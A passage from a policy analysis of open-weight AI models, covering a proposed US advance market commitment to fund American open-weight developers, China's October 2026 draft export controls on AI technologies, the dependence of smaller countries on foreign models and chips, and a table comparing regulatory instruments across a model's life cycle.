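Hedlin proposes that the US government use an advance market commitment to fund competitive open-weight models. The government would set performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to American developers whose open-weight models meet them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Governments and charities used the same idea in 2009, when they committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

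The promise is supposed to attract private investors, who have been reluctant to fund developers that give their models away. A developer that expects a 25 percent chance of earning a $2 billion payment can reasonably spend up to about $500 million on the attempt. Hedlin thinks the promised payments would have to total tens of billions of dollars. He also wants the agencies that benefit most from self-hosting to prefer secure American open-weight models when they buy, and he wants closed developers to sell American open-weight companies the right to train on the closed models' output.

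He also expects a diplomatic benefit. If the United States and China both published frontier models, they would make similar sacrifices by agreeing to common safety standards. At present, an American proposal to limit open weights looks like an attempt to weaken a competitor.

An obvious objection is the cost, since a $20 billion commitment would be 2,000 times CAISI's current annual budget. Paying on delivery ensures that taxpayers do not pay a developer that produces nothing, but they could still pay for a model that would have been released anyway. Nvidia and Amazon already release open-weight models because these help sell chips and cloud services.

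Models also improve faster than governments can revise criteria. A performance target that looked ambitious when Congress approved the money might be ordinary a year later, and the government would then be buying something that Chinese developers give away. It could avoid this by setting a moving target, such as matching the best closed model from six months earlier on private tests. A moving target is riskier for developers, so the payment would have to be larger.

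The safety criteria would be the hardest part. Hedlin argues that American researchers are well placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which other developers could copy. No published method yet withstands a determined attacker, so if the government required one that did, perhaps no developer would qualify for the money. If it required only a high refusal rate, it might be paying for the release of a dangerous model. A better criterion would be that testers cannot fine-tune the model to outperform existing open models at hacking or biology. This would sometimes rule out the most capable models, so the government would have to accept models that lag behind them or pay for models that are strong in other subjects.

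### China's controls

Chinese policy matters more to the supply of open-weight models than any American rule. China's commerce ministry met with Chinese developers in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to Beijing's growing worry about the models' cyberattack capabilities.

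On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. A Chinese researcher told Global Times that "core" large models would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted.

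EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft's two entries on hacking would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Finding flaws is also useful for defence, which may be why those exports would be restricted rather than banned.

The ministry counts sending a restricted model abroad to run on foreign computers as an export, but not letting foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface. The American order in June did nearly the opposite, treating foreign use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. AsiaOne notes that the Chinese version could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches transfers of the underlying technology. It would also encourage them to sell access instead of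 publishing weights.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so developers everywhere could keep using GLM-5.3, but Z.ai might need a licence before it published a more capable successor. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that open-source exports will get a simplified licence. The effect depends on how officials define an "important" model and whether a simplified licence takes days or months to get.

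Some requirements took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers, and they must do so until the final rules arrive. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Two weeks later, Moonshot's weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Hugging Face. At least in its first weeks, the new system did not stop China's leading developers from publishing models. Public consultation on the draft list ran until 15 November, and the final version may differ.

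The draft fits a pattern that Cheung and Wang had described in August in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They expected China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones at home. They also explain that Beijing is unlikely to stop open releases altogether, because open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chip makers common models to design for.

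China is the first major producer of open-weight models to move towards licensing their release. This may give other countries some protection, since criminals abroad will not be able to get a model from an official upload if Beijing considers it too dangerous to export. But Beijing is judging the danger to China, so it could approve a model that threatens foreign hospitals or hold back one that would help defend them, and foreigners would have no way to appeal.

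### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer, and in 2026 the two main suppliers, the United States and China, both showed that they might cut off access. After the American order against Anthropic, Saif Khan said at a CNAS event that he saw more calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI a country relies on. He expected this to lead much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The Chinese draft followed four months later. CNAS introduced its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by describing the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models, with implications for AI sovereignty.

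Open weights give such countries limited protection. A ministry that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Beijing cuts off access, but it would lose later versions and the developer's fixes, so its model would slowly fall behind. This might not matter for years if the ministry uses the model to summarise letters, but it could matter within months if it uses the model to defend networks against attackers who have newer ones.

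Users can also come to depend on the products and services around a model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to the way Huawei built its position in foreign telephone networks. Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the related products and services, and profit from the resulting dependence. At the CNAS event, another speaker warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

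A country that runs GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence on ordinary chips can switch to another model fairly easily. Switching becomes much harder once the same supplier also provides the cloud service, the engineers and the software that connects the model to government records. Governments can reduce the risk of dependence by buying these separately.

Countries that use free Chinese weights may still depend on the United States for the chips to run them. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Singaporean agency that wanted its own server for SEA-LION might have to wait for an American licence, while a qualifying American cloud company could import the same chips without one.

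Governments can take some cheap precautions. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on one ordinary hard drive, so a government can store every important model on the day it is released, along with the software needed to run it. It can also test a second model from a different country on its main tasks, and keep its own language data and tests so that it can adapt whichever model remains available. Training a national model like Apertus costs far more. This makes most sense for a group of countries that share languages or already own a supercomputer, and as insurance rather than to compete with frontier models.

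### When each instrument can act

The table follows an open-weight model from before its training to after its release.

| Instrument | Before training | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit the computing power available to a developer | Can slow further training | Limit who can run the largest models |
| Public funding and advance payments | Influence the data, size and safeguards | Can make payment depend on a test | Can pay for a better alternative |
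| US voluntary framework | No effect | Would allow testing if officials include open models | No effect on existing copies |
| EU AI Act | Requires notice once a developer knows it will cross the threshold | Requires testing and risk reduction above the threshold | Allows fines and removal of the developer's own upload |
| China's draft export controls | No direct effect | Could require registration or a licence, or prohibit release abroad | Exempt technology that is already public |
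| Order against a hosted service, as in June 2026 | No effect | Can stop public access while the developer alone holds the weights | Affects only the developer's own service |
| Ban on hosting | No effect | Warns developers and hosts in advance | Reaches large models on domestic servers, but few small ones |
| Ban on commercial use | No effect | Reduces the developer's expected market | Reaches law-abiding companies |
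| Ban on downloading | No effect | Warns users in advance | Very hard to enforce |
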